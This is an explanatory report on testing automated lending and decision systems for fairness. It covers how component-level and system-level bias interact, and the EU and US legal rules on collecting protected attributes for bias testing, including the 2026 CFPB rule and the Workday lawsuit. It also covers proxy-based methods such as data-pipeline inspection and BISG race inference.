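A lender with money for only 100 loans might consider applications in order until the money runs out. Even if it judges each application fairly, late applicants have no chance, and friends of the staff may hear about the offer first. If the lender has the full list of applicants, it can shuffle the list before it starts. Dwork and Ilvento prove that this preserves individual fairness. They also prove that no procedure can guarantee fairness if the lender must decide as people arrive, does not know how many will come, and cannot rule out an order that works against someone.

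Quotas can also force a lender to treat equally qualified applicants differently. Suppose an investor requires that half of the 100 loans go to first-time borrowers, and 50 of them apply along with 250 other people. Each first-time borrower has five equally qualified counterparts among the others. All 50 first-time borrowers must get loans, which leaves 50 loans for the other 250 applicants, an average chance of one in five. At least one of those 250 therefore has at most a 20% chance of a loan, while an equally qualified first-time borrower has a 100% chance.

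### Unfair-looking components that form a fair system

A system can also be fair when one of its components is unfair. In the opening example, if the income rule stayed unchanged, raising the impact ratio from 0.625 to 0.8 would require the model to approve about 77% of the people in group B who reach it, compared with 60% in group A. A tester who looked only at the model would calculate a ratio of 0.78 and report that it was unfair to group A. Whether a lender could legally make such an adjustment is a separate question.

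Dwork and Ilvento give a procedure of this kind for individuals. In the website example, the card department leaves the space free for Ana 80% of the time and for Ben 20% of the time. The loan department can correct for this by considering Ben whenever the space is free and Ana only a quarter of the times it is free, so that both see the loan with probability 0.1. A test of the loan department alone would appear to show that it heavily favours Ben, because when the space is free it shows him the loan with probability 0.5 and Ana with probability 0.125.

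This correction helps nobody, since it lowers Ana's chance from 0.4 to 0.1 and leaves Ben's unchanged. It also depends on knowing exactly how often each person arrives, so a change in the card department's policy would make the loan department's policy unfair. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that tests of separate components cannot safely show either that a system is fair or that it is unfair.

### How preparing the data changes fairness

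These results show that fair components can form an unfair system, but measurements are needed to show how often they do. Biswas and Rajan (2021), in *Fair Preprocessing*, studied the steps that turn raw data into something a model can learn from, such as filling gaps, rescaling numbers and choosing which variables to keep. They collected 37 programs with 69 such steps, mostly from Kaggle, a website where data scientists share their work. For each step, they trained the model with and without it, repeated this ten times, and compared the two sets of predictions for the same people.

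One program used the German Credit data, a public set of 1,000 borrowers, to predict who was a good credit risk. It rated women a good risk half a percentage point more often than men. Without its two preparation steps, it rated women a good risk 11.7 points less often than men. The step responsible, which kept only the variables that best predicted the outcome, changed the prediction from good to bad for 1.1% of women and 3.6% of men. The program was nearly even because this step offset a bias from elsewhere. However, the test data had only about 300 borrowers, so the changed predictions amount to roughly one woman and seven men, and Biswas and Rajan note that results on the smaller datasets varied a lot between runs.

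Several of their findings could apply to a lender. Deleting incomplete records made two programs less fair, and filling the gaps with typical values did less harm. Incomplete records tend to be more common in minority groups, so deleting them leaves the model with fewer examples of those groups. Techniques for balancing the numbers of good and bad outcomes in the training data had the largest effects, and increased bias in three of the four datasets tested. Many of the most biased steps also made the model more accurate, which gives a data scientist a reason to keep them.

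The same preparation step did not always have the same effect. A common method of rescaling numbers favoured one sex with one type of model and the other sex with another. In the COMPAS data on reoffending, a step that removed more men than women changed the fairness measures by less than 0.005. A lender therefore could not assume that any program built from approved preparation steps would be fair.

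### Systems with several models

Many products combine the outputs of several models. *Practical Compositional Fairness* (Wang, Thain and colleagues, 2019) studies recommenders, which rank items such as books or videos for each user. In one of its examples, one model predicts the chance that a user clicks on a book, another predicts the rating the user would then give it, and the system multiplies the two predictions to rank the books.

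| | Book 1 | Book 2 | Book 3 | Book 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Non-white | Non-white | White | White |
| Chance of a click | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Predicted rating | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Ranking the books by either prediction alone puts one book from each group of authors in the top two, but ranking them by the product of the two predictions puts books by white authors in both places.

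Wang and colleagues at Google then measured a large recommender in real use. They took pairs of items, one from each of two groups, where the user had clicked on only one item, and counted how often the system had ranked the clicked item higher. It did so 74.1% of the time when the clicked item came from one group and 58.6% when it came from the other, a gap of 15.5 percentage points. The system had three models, one for clicks and two for satisfaction. When the researchers simulated a fair version of one model at a time, the gap fell to between 7.6 and 12.5 points. When they simulated fair versions of all three, it fell to 2.4 points. Retraining the models to be fairer produced a similar pattern, with a gap of 1.3 points after all three were retrained.

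This is the best evidence that fair components can form a nearly fair system, and it somewhat weakens the case for Dwork and Ilvento's pessimism. Wang and colleagues attribute the result to this recommender's design, in which the models' outputs mostly agreed. They proved that fair components form a fair system when the distribution of scores meets certain conditions, but a lender would have to check whether its own system met them.

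Researchers have recently begun to study this problem in groups of language models that discuss a case before deciding it. *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (2025) measured bias as the difference in accuracy between groups of people. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Nemo each had a bias of 0.115 or less, but their combined bias was above 0.13. Across many combinations, bias often fell modestly but occasionally rose sharply, so testing only a handful could give a lender false confidence. Newer models have replaced these three, so these figures are a poor guide to current products.

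*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) reports that when two language models negotiated how to allocate resources, one that followed an ethical framework could partly moderate the demographic bias of an opponent set up to be biased. The paper recommends evaluating the system as a whole. *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says little research has examined how bias changes as it passes between models, though it cites one design in which giving models specialised roles reduced differences between speakers of different dialects.

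### Thresholds and human overrides

In *Hidden Technical Debts for Fair Machine Learning in Financial Services*, Huang, Nourian and Griest (2021) warn that bias can enter lending systems through thresholds set by hand, estimates that fill gaps in an applicant's data, and people who override decisions. All three worked at FICO, a credit-scoring company.

A threshold can produce different approval rates for two groups with the same average score. Suppose group A's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and group B's from 25 to 75. Both groups average 50, and a threshold of 50 approves half of each. If a manager raises the threshold to 70, the system approves 30% of group A and 10% of group B. A test that compared average scores would still pass, because the model has not changed.

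Overrides are harder to assess. Huang and colleagues name them as a source of bias but do not measure their effect, which could be substantial. Suppose loan officers in the opening example approved a quarter of the people the model had refused in group A, but none of those it had refused in group B. The lender would then approve 56 people in group A and 30 in group B, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.625 to 0.54.

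To look for this, a tester could take applicants with similar scores and compare how often officers changed the result in each group, counting refusals turned into approvals separately from approvals turned into refusals. Officers may have good reasons for a difference, such as documents the model never received. A large gap would justify reading the files but would not by itself prove discrimination.

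### Finding the component responsible

A lender whose system has an impact ratio of 0.625 needs to know what to repair. The usual method is to replace or bypass one component, rerun the same applications and see how the ratio changes. Biswas and Rajan did this by removing preparation steps, or replacing them with a neutral alternative when the program could not run without them. Wang and colleagues saved computation by simulating a model with no gap instead of retraining one. They gave each item in one group the score of the item with the same rank in the other group.

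This worked well in the Google recommender. Repairing each of the three models on its own reduced the gap by 0.066, 0.078 and 0.030, a total of 0.174. Repairing all three together moved it by 0.178, slightly past zero. When effects add up like this, a team can start with the model that contributes most.

The disparities caused by each component don't necessarily add up. Suppose 20 of the 100 applicants in group A and 50 of the 100 in group B have low incomes, and the income rule and the model would each refuse all of these applicants and no one else. Using both then produces the same gap in refusal rates as using either alone, 30 percentage points.

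| Version of the system | Approved in group A | Approved in group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As built | 80 | 50 | 0.625 |
| Income rule bypassed | 80 | 50 | 0.625 |
| Model replaced by one that approves everybody | 80 | 50 | 0.625 |
| Both changes | 100 | 100 | 1 |

Changing either component alone makes no difference, so a tester who tried them one at a time would find neither at fault. This case is realistic because a scoring model that takes income as an input may well learn to do what the income rule does.

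Components can also be biased in opposite directions, so that repairing one makes the system worse. In other cases, repairing either component helps, but repairing both helps less. Wang and colleagues found this with artificial data in which two models' scores moved in opposite directions for one group. The gap began at 0.54. Rescaling one model's scores cut it to 0.23 and rescaling the other's cut it to 0.15, but rescaling both left it at 0.39.

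Testing every combination would be thorough, but a system with seven replaceable parts has 128 of them, and some would be hard to interpret. For example, if the lender bypasses the income rule, the model has to score people with lower incomes than any borrower in its training data. Nobody knows what a loan officer would have decided about these people, because their applications never reached one.

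It is easier to start by counting how many people in each group pass each stage. Because the stage ratios multiply to give the system's ratio, the counts show where the gap appears. In the opening example, it appears at the income rule. It also appears there in the table above, but only because that rule comes first, and removing the rule would change nothing. It makes sense to use the counts to choose which components to replace, and then to replace them both one at a time and together.

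### Checking the design before the system runs

All of these methods need a working system. *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes looking for some problems earlier, in the design. The check would examine the data and rules around the model, without assuming anything about how the model works or what it outputs.

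One of their examples is a diagram of the steps in a loan application. The system sends the application to one model if the applicant's income is above 5,000, and to another otherwise. If income is a proxy for age in this population, a check that follows the arrows in the diagram could warn that an applicant's age affects which model evaluates the application, before anyone has trained either model.

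In another example, a bank checks new customers for money laundering. The law justifies using nationality and place of birth for that purpose, and the check produces a risk score. The bank then passes the score to a model that sets credit limits. That model never receives nationality itself, but the score is partly derived from it. A tester would find this by tracing where each input came from, but would probably miss it by examining only the credit model's list of inputs.

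Ramadan and colleagues also want each fairness requirement to list the data that the system may use even if the result disadvantages a protected group. This matters a lot in lending, where income is an obvious thing to ask about but also a likely proxy for membership of a protected group. Without a list of justified uses, the check would flag almost every useful input.

Most of this work is still planned. The researchers intend to build two tools, FairReq to help engineers write fairness requirements and FairCheck to verify them. Both would use a knowledge graph, a structured network of fairness concepts and legal rules, which the researchers also have yet to build. They plan to generate test cases automatically from the design and to use artificial applicants where privacy law restricts the use of real applicants' data. Ramadan's earlier tool, MBFair, checks designs, but only for individual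 fairness in software made of explicit if-then rules.

Even a finished version could not measure a gap. It could show that the income rule depends on a proxy, but the diagram would look the same whether the impact ratio was 0.625 or 0.95. It would also show that a loan officer can override the model, but not whether officers do so more often for one group.

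## What the law says about protected attributes and the data for testing them

If groups A and B in the earlier example are ethnic groups and the application form has no question about ethnicity, the lender cannot calculate its impact ratio. The law may also prevent it from adding the question. US credit law generally forbids lenders to ask about race, religion or sex, and EU data protection law generally forbids companies to process data on ethnic origin or health. A lender can be liable for a gap between groups even where these laws prevent it from collecting the data needed to measure the gap.

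Both bans protect applicants. A loan officer who does not know an applicant's religion cannot refuse her because of it, and a company with no health records cannot leak them. The bans work less well for a learned model, which can pick up much of the same information from proxies such as a postcode. A ban may therefore keep the attribute from the tester while its proxies still affect the score. Lawmakers on both sides of the Atlantic have responded with exceptions for testing. Whether a lender needs an exception depends partly on the kind of discrimination it is looking for.

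### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

In US law, disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means applying a neutral-looking policy that harms a protected group more than others and lacks a legitimate justification. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in employment law in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* EU law distinguishes similarly between direct and indirect discrimination.

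The loan system's income rule passed 80% of group A and 50% of group B. The rule is disparate treatment only if the lender chose it to keep group B out or applied it more strictly to group B. Under a disparate impact standard, the gap alone requires the lender to justify the rule.

The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), long set out when a lender could justify a practice with a disproportionately negative effect. The practice had to meet a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well in a less disparate way. Otherwise, it could be unlawful. The commentary gave the example of a minimum income for an overdraft, which is very close to the loan system.

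A test for disparate treatment checks whether the protected attribute affects the decision. Without data about real applicants, the tester can read the model's list of inputs or submit two invented applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. Comparing how often loan officers override the model for each group does require data about real applicants. None of these tests shows why the lender adopted a rule, so an investigator would turn to emails and meeting minutes to find out.

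A test for disparate impact compares outcomes among real applicants, so the tester nearly always has to know or estimate which group each applicant belongs to. The test also involves more than calculating a ratio. For example, to find out whether a rule with less disparate impact would work, a lender might rerun last year's applications with a lower minimum income and estimate how approvals and defaults would change.

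The current commentary on Regulation B says that scoring systems generally "treat all applicants objectively", but that problems could arise where a lender combines a score with individual discretion. In the loan system, this makes the officer's override the main place to test for disparate treatment. The commentary's view of scoring systems is reasonable for a model whose inputs include no protected attributes, though the inputs may still include proxies for them.

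### Article 4a of the EU's AI Act

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. The categories include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. A European lender can therefore compare men with women under the ordinary data protection rules but needs an exception to compare ethnic groups. One exception, in Article 9(2)(g), covers processing that serves a substantial public interest and has a basis in EU or national law.

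The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, provides such a basis. Its Article 10(2) requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems or put them on the market, to examine the data behind high-risk systems for harmful biases (point f) and to take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases they identify (point g). Article 10(5) originally let these providers use special-category data for this purpose. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, replaced that paragraph with a broader Article 4a.

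The new article also covers deployers (the organisations that use an AI system) and AI systems and models that are not high-risk. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justify this wider coverage on the grounds that harmful biases can result from what deployers do and can arise in systems that are not high-risk.

This matters for system-level tests. If a lender buys its scoring model, the vendor is normally the provider and the lender the deployer. The lender has its own income rule, threshold and loan officers. Under Article 10(5), only the vendor could use ethnicity data to look for bias, but it could not see most of the system. Now the lender too can rely on Article 4a to use that data.

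Everyone who relies on the article must show that the processing is strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, and must meet six further conditions. Deployers, and providers of systems that are not high-risk, must also be looking for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs and create a feedback loop.

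| Condition in Article 4a(1) | What it would mean for the lender |
|---|---|
| (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively | Show that invented applicants or anonymous records would not reveal the bias |
| (b) Technical limits on re-use, with up-to-date security and privacy measures | Replace names with codes and block other uses, such as marketing |
| (c) Strict, documented control of access | Let only authorised staff with a duty of confidentiality open the data |
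| (d) No transfer to other parties, and no access by them | Keep the data inside the company |
| (e) Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | Set a deletion date and act earlier if the repair is finished |
| (f) Written reasons in the processing records | Explain why the data were strictly necessary and why other data would not do |

Condition (a) depends on what the lender is testing. Synthetic applicants can show whether a model reacts to a surname, so a lender would struggle to justify using real ethnicity data for that. But the tester would have to invent the applicants' incomes, so synthetic data cannot show how many real people in each group fall below the minimum income. An anonymised table of ethnicity and outcomes is enough to calculate an impact ratio, but somebody has to link each person's ethnicity to a decision before removing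 the names, and that step is processing of special-category data. Strict necessity also limits the amount of data, so a lender would have trouble defending the collection of data on 200,000 applicants if a sample of 5,000 would be enough.

The ban on transfers makes unfairness harder to diagnose when several companies supply parts of a system. A lender that finds a gap between ethnic groups cannot send its ethnicity data to the model vendor to find the cause. It could send figures that identify nobody, such as the average score for each group, or run the vendor's test code on its own computers. It is unclear from the wording whether an outside auditor working for the lender counts as another party.

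Deletion protects applicants but makes repeat testing harder. If the lender corrected a bias in March and deleted the data, and the vendor supplied a new version of the model in September, the lender would have to collect ethnicity data again to test it. An auditor who doubted the March result could check the stored counts and the code, but could not rerun the test on the original data.

The European Commission's draft relaxed "strictly necessary" to "necessary". In a joint opinion in January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported the draft's aim but asked lawmakers to keep the stricter standard. They also asked them to limit the wider permission to cases where bias could have sufficiently serious effects. The final law restores strict necessity and lists the kinds of harm that count, but it sets no minimum level of seriousness.

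Article 4a permits the use of data, but its wider part expressly creates no duty to look for bias. For high-risk systems, that duty comes from Article 10, which applies later than the permission. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses the AI Act lists as high-risk, which include credit scoring of individuals, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery and medical devices. Lawmakers postponed both dates partly because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. According to the recitals, the permission should be available earlier so that providers can find and correct biases while they prepare.

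### What US lenders may ask

Congress passed ECOA in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status, and in 1976 it added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and some other grounds. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now writes Regulation B. According to the FDIC, which insures US bank deposits and supervises many banks, a lender may not ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex unless it has a duty to collect the information or a listed exception applies. Age is easier to test because the loan system already sends each applicant's date of birth to the credit data company.

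By contrast, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.5* notes that mortgage lenders covered by the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act generally have to collect and report applicants' race, ethnicity and sex. Small-business lenders will have their own data requirements under a separate CFPB rule, with a compliance date of 1 January 2028. Neither requirement covers ordinary personal loans, so lenders that make them have to rely on the exceptions.

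The most useful of these is the self-test, which a lender runs to check its own compliance with ECOA. Congress added incentives for self-testing in 1996, and the Federal Reserve (2003), which wrote Regulation B at the time, created an exception that lets lenders collect otherwise forbidden data for a privileged self-test. A government agency or an applicant alleging a violation generally cannot obtain the results of a privileged self-test or use them against the lender.

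Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*, the privilege covers only voluntary tests, so data that a government authority requires do not qualify. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.15* explains that if the results show that a violation is more likely than not, the lender must take appropriate corrective action to keep the privilege. A test that finds no violation is also privileged. The lender may not use the collected data to judge anyone's creditworthiness, so the tester has to store them where the scoring model cannot access them.

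Privilege encourages nervous lenders to look for problems, but it also keeps the results from the applicants they concern. Regulators and campaign groups would learn little from these tests about whether lenders were improving.

### The April 2026 rule on disparate impact

Regulation B had recognised disparate impact, which it called the "effects test", since 1977. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April and effective from 21 July 2026, replaced this with a statement that ECOA does not provide for the effects test. Neutral criteria are still unlawful if they work as proxies that a lender designed or applied to intentionally advantage or disadvantage people based on a protected attribute. This legal meaning of a proxy is much narrower than the statistical one, which doesn't require intent.

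The rule follows Executive Order 14281 of April 2025, which made it US policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". But an executive order cannot change a statute, so the CFPB's main argument concerns the wording of ECOA.

ECOA forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" a protected attribute. In a 2015 housing case, *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court held that anti-discrimination laws cover disparate impact when their text refers to the consequences of actions and that reading fits their purpose. Employment law has such wording in "otherwise adversely affect", and the Fair Housing Act has it in "otherwise make unavailable". The CFPB found no similar wording in ECOA. It noted that the 1977 regulation was based entirely on ECOA's legislative history, meaning the congressional committee reports on the bill.

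Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. Critics cited a 1976 Senate report stating that courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives. They also pointed to ECOA's punitive damages provision, under which courts consider how far a violation was intentional. This seems to imply that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB replied that there are degrees of intent.

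The critics' best textual argument comes from *Inclusive Communities*. The Supreme Court found that another section of the Fair Housing Act, on property loans and similar transactions, also covers disparate impact, although its wording is close to ECOA's and does not mention effects. The CFPB answered that this section exempts property appraisers in a way that would be pointless if the law covered only disparate treatment, and that ECOA has no comparable exemption. This is a serious answer, but the CFPB acknowledges that courts have the final say on what a statute means, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA covers disparate impact. Of the four federal appeals courts that the CFPB discusses, two assumed that it does and two accepted this with little analysis, one of the latter in a decision later vacated on other grounds.

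The CFPB also worries that fear of liability leads lenders to balance outcomes by race, which may be unconstitutional, and discourages them from using new methods that could widen access to credit. Opponents objected that the CFPB gave no examples of such balancing, and that intent is hard to prove, especially when a learned model makes the assessment. That second point is strong for learned models, because if training gives heavy weight to a variable that happens to track ethnicity, there may be no human decision that could show intent. The ban on deliberate proxies would cover a lender that chose the variable because it tracks ethnicity, but not one whose model came to rely on it only through training.

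The CFPB expects the rule to save lenders some of the time they spend "creating, testing, validating, and auditing models" for disparate impact. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reports to Congress, noted that the CFPB had no data to estimate the savings. The CFPB also accepts that some people may be refused credit or pay more for it, though it thinks other laws may severely limit these effects.

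The Fair Housing Act still covers home loans, and the Supreme Court's ruling on disparate impact under the Act stands. Some state laws similar to ECOA also recognise disparate impact. In the loan system, a mortgage decision could lead to a claim under the Act, while a personal loan decision might lead to one only under the law of the applicant's state. One commenter expected banks' compliance programmes to change little as a result. A lender that operates in many states would be unwise to stop testing.

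A lender may be less sure how to test, though. A self-test has to check compliance with ECOA, and under the CFPB's reading, a gap in approval rates does not by itself violate ECOA. A lender that collected applicants' race only to calculate an impact ratio might therefore find it harder to claim the exception. It could argue that a gap is a reason to look for disparate treatment, and it would be safer if it designed the test to do so. Lenders also asked the CFPB to confirm that they may still estimate the make-up of their applicant pool from proxies. The agency neither confirmed nor forbade this, saying that the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

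The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which opposes the rule, reported a lawsuit in the federal court for the District of Columbia to vacate it. If the lawsuit succeeds, the effects test could return to the regulation, and lenders that had stopped keeping evidence for their income rules would have to reconstruct that evidence.

### Whether the vendor or the employer answers for a tool

When a company screens people with software it bought, the law also has to determine who is responsible for the result. The best-known US case is *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in 2023 against a company that sells personnel software to employers. Derek Mobley claims that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers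 had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026).

Workday was not the prospective employer for those jobs, and it argued that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in northern California, allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Mobley had alleged that employers delegated the task of rejecting candidates, which they would traditionally do themselves, to Workday's software. In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join Mobley's age discrimination claim.

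The case widened in June 2026, when the court refused to dismiss further claims concerning disability discrimination and California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reported that the judge found this argument "odd" from a California company, since it might expose Workday to the laws of all 50 states instead. In these rulings, the court decided which claims may proceed, not whether the software discriminated.

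Whether the law holds employers, vendors or both liable will affect who has a reason to test. An employer with 40 applicants for a job can learn little from an impact ratio, while a vendor could pool applicants from hundreds of employers and find a gap that none of them could detect alone. A pooled test could still miss a gap caused by one employer's settings, such as a qualification that no other employer requires. Vendors would have less reason to run the pooled test if they weren't liable, and employers could neglect their own settings if liability fell only on vendors. Making both liable would probably produce the most useful testing, even with some duplication. Cities can also require audits directly, as New York has with its bias audit law for hiring tools.

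The AI Act addresses part of this problem in its amended Article 25, which requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers of models, services or components to agree in writing what information, technical access and help the provider will receive. A lender that built its own scoring system around the purchased credit data feed would be a provider, and could use such an agreement to get what it needed for its tests. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model.

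US credit rules give lenders at least one testing duty. Regulation B lets a scoring system use age as a predictive factor only if the system is statistically sound. A lender may use a system developed from the pooled data of several lenders, but it must validate that system on its own data once that data is available. The validation tests how well the score predicts repayment, so a lender could meet the duty without comparing approval rates between groups.

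## Testing with missing protected attributes and limited data

A lender with no record of its applicants' ethnicity may still need to test for ethnic bias, because its system could use other details as proxies for ethnicity. In their survey of fairness testing, Chen and colleagues note that fairness through unawareness, the idea that a system is fair if it doesn't use protected attributes, ignores such proxies. They define it as giving the same outcome to any two people whose other details are identical.

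Suppose 80% of group A live in the north of a city and 80% of group B live in the south. The scoring model has no ethnicity field, but it has learned from past loans to favour the north. The system approves 70% of northern applicants and 40% of southern ones, whatever their group. It therefore approves 64% of group A and 46% of group B. The impact ratio is 0.72, which fails the four-fifths rule even though applicants with identical details always get identical results.

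Ramadan and colleagues describe a 2016 case in which Amazon's software excluded some African American neighbourhoods from a free delivery service, even though it did not use any customer's ethnicity. Where the law permits, a lender is better off storing the protected attribute separately, for testing only, than deleting it everywhere.

### Predicting the attribute from the other inputs

A data scientist can test how much the remaining inputs reveal about the protected attribute by training a second model to predict it from them. This requires a sample of people whose group is known, with some held back to score the predictions. Balanced accuracy is a better score than overall accuracy, which can hide failures on a small group. It is the average, across groups, of the percentage of people the model identifies correctly. With two groups, a model that gives everyone the same answer scores 50%,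 the same as random guessing.

In the city example, guessing the group from the area alone gives a balanced accuracy of 80%. Accuracy that high proves that the inputs carry information about the group, so the scoring model could treat the groups differently. It does not prove that the model does so, since the model may give the area no weight. It also does not show that an input such as income is unjustified.

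A low score can prove more. If b is the best balanced accuracy that any predictor could achieve from these inputs, the approval rates of the two groups can differ by at most

largest possible gap = 2b − 1

To see why, we can treat every approval as a guess of "group A" and every refusal as a guess of "group B". If the approval rates differ by g, these guesses have a balanced accuracy of (1 + g)/2, which cannot exceed b. The approval rates can therefore differ by at most 60 percentage points when b is 80%, and by at most 10 when b is 55%.

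Nobody knows b. A better predictor might find a pattern that the data scientist's model missed, so a low score from a weak model proves little. Even a true limit of 10 percentage points would allow approval rates of 15% and 5%, an impact ratio of 0.33. The limit also covers only decisions that depend on the tested inputs, and a loan officer may see other information, such as the applicant's name.

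### Checks that a program can run on the data

Some faults in the data are easier to find, and a program can look for them every time the lender retrains its model.

| Constraint | What the program does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden fields stay out of model inputs and logs | Compares field names and stored values with a list | Proxies, and fields with unfamiliar names or codes |
| Each group has enough cases | Counts people in each group and combination of groups | Whether those people resemble current applicants |
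| Missing values are about equally common | Compares the share of blanks in each field | Blanks that an earlier step has filled |
| Labels are about equally accurate | Compares recorded outcomes with a sample that staff have checked | Mistakes by the staff |
| Filters and joins preserve group shares | Compares shares before and after each step | Which members of a group disappeared |

Counts shrink quickly when a tester examines the overlap between groups. If 10% of a lender's 20,000 past borrowers belong to an ethnic minority and 5% are under 25, only about 100 are likely to be both. If a tenth of those defaulted, the model has ten defaults to learn from. The number of cases needed depends on how much sampling error the tester can accept.

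A label is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, in this case whether a borrower repaid a loan. Suppose the records wrongly list 2% of group A's repaid loans as defaults, and 8% of group B's. The model will learn to underestimate how often group B repays, and a test on the same records will not reveal the mistake. A program can compare the two error rates, but only after somebody has checked a sample of files by hand.

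### Following groups through each filter and join

Most of these checks examine a finished table, but the last one has to track how the table is made. The open-source library mlinspect does this for Python programs that prepare training data. Grafberger, Guha and colleagues (2021) illustrate it in *mlinspect* with four people and a filter that keeps only postcode 123.

| Age | Postcode | Result |
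|---|---|---|
| 60 | 123 | Kept |
| 60 | 123 | Kept |
| 20 | 456 | Removed |
| 20 | 123 | Kept |

The filter reduces the share of people who are 20 years old from a half to a third, even though it doesn't use age. mlinspect warns the data scientist if the change in the age distribution exceeds a chosen threshold.

Grafberger, Stoyanovich and Schelter explain how the mlinspect library tracks groups through data preparation in *Lightweight Inspection of Data Preprocessing in Native Machine Learning Pipelines*. As the program runs, mlinspect intercepts its calls to two common data-handling libraries, pandas and scikit-learn, and builds a graph of the filters, joins and other operations. It attaches a group label to each row and passes the label on to the rows that each operation produces. If the groups are based on age, for example, mlinspect can still count them at every later step after the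 program deletes the age column. The data scientist does not have to rewrite the program.

Their main example, a program that prepares hospital data, contains several possible faults of this kind. It joins patients to their medical histories, which drops anyone without a history. It fills blanks in the race field with the most common value, which records those patients as members of the majority group. It also turns surnames into numbers using a published table that may lack rare non-Western names. The library has a check for missing names and another that searches the model's inputs for forbidden fields.

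Joins can do more damage than filters because nobody chooses which rows a join removes. *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (Belhajjame, Mezrioui and Zhao, 2025) gives a small example in which a table of two women and two men is joined to a table of names that covers only the men, so both women are dropped. The paper's method records which input rows produced each output row, so a tester can look up who is missing. A lender could lose applicants in the same way if the credit data company found no file for them.

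A warning from mlinspect is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a fault, since a filter that removes duplicate records may properly change the groups' shares. A filter can also introduce bias without triggering a warning, for example by keeping 100 people from each group but discarding all of group B's good borrowers. The library also examines only one operation at a time. With a threshold of five percentage points, three filters that each lower a group's share by four points would all pass, though together they lower it by twelve. In *Instrumentation and Analysis of Native ML Pipelines via Logical Query Plans*, Grafberger (2024) wants later tools to overcome this limit. The original prototype did not cover every function in the two libraries, or programs with custom functions, branches and loops.

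A second tool, mlwhatif, measures how a step affects the result. It creates variants of the program, for example with a different filter, then runs them and compares their accuracy or a fairness metric. Biswas and Rajan did much the same by hand. Both tools need data on which group each person belongs to, so a lender without that data has to find a substitute.

### Surveys and inference from names and addresses

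The simplest substitute is a voluntary survey. LinkedIn runs one, but only about 6% of its US members have stated their race or ethnicity, according to Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*. The people who answer also differ from those who don't. If refused applicants in group B tend to ignore a lender's survey, that group's approval rate will look too high. LinkedIn's researchers tried to correct for this statistically. They estimated the direction correctly but had trouble estimating the size.

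US lenders and regulators have often inferred race instead, using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines two facts from the census: how people with a given surname describe their race, and where people of each race live. For surname s, area g and race r, the probability is

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

where the sum runs over all races r′. Suppose there are two groups, and 40% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group A. Her area is home to one in 10,000 of all members of group A and four in 10,000 of group B. The probability that she belongs to group A is 0.4 × 1 ÷ (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 4), or 14%.

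The BISG formula assumes that surname and area are unrelated within each race. This is doubtful, because relatives who share a surname often live near each other. The CFPB used BISG to support a case against Ally Bank over car loans, and the case ended in a $98 million settlement (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019, *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*).

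Voter files that record race allow a direct check of BISG's accuracy. *STRATA* (2025) reports a 15.1% error rate for BISG on Florida voters. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested a version that also uses first names on 1.85 million North Carolina voters, assigning each voter to the most probable group. About 81% of the labels were right, but accuracy differed widely by race. The method correctly labelled 91% of white voters but only 65% of Black voters, and it labelled 32% of Black voters white.

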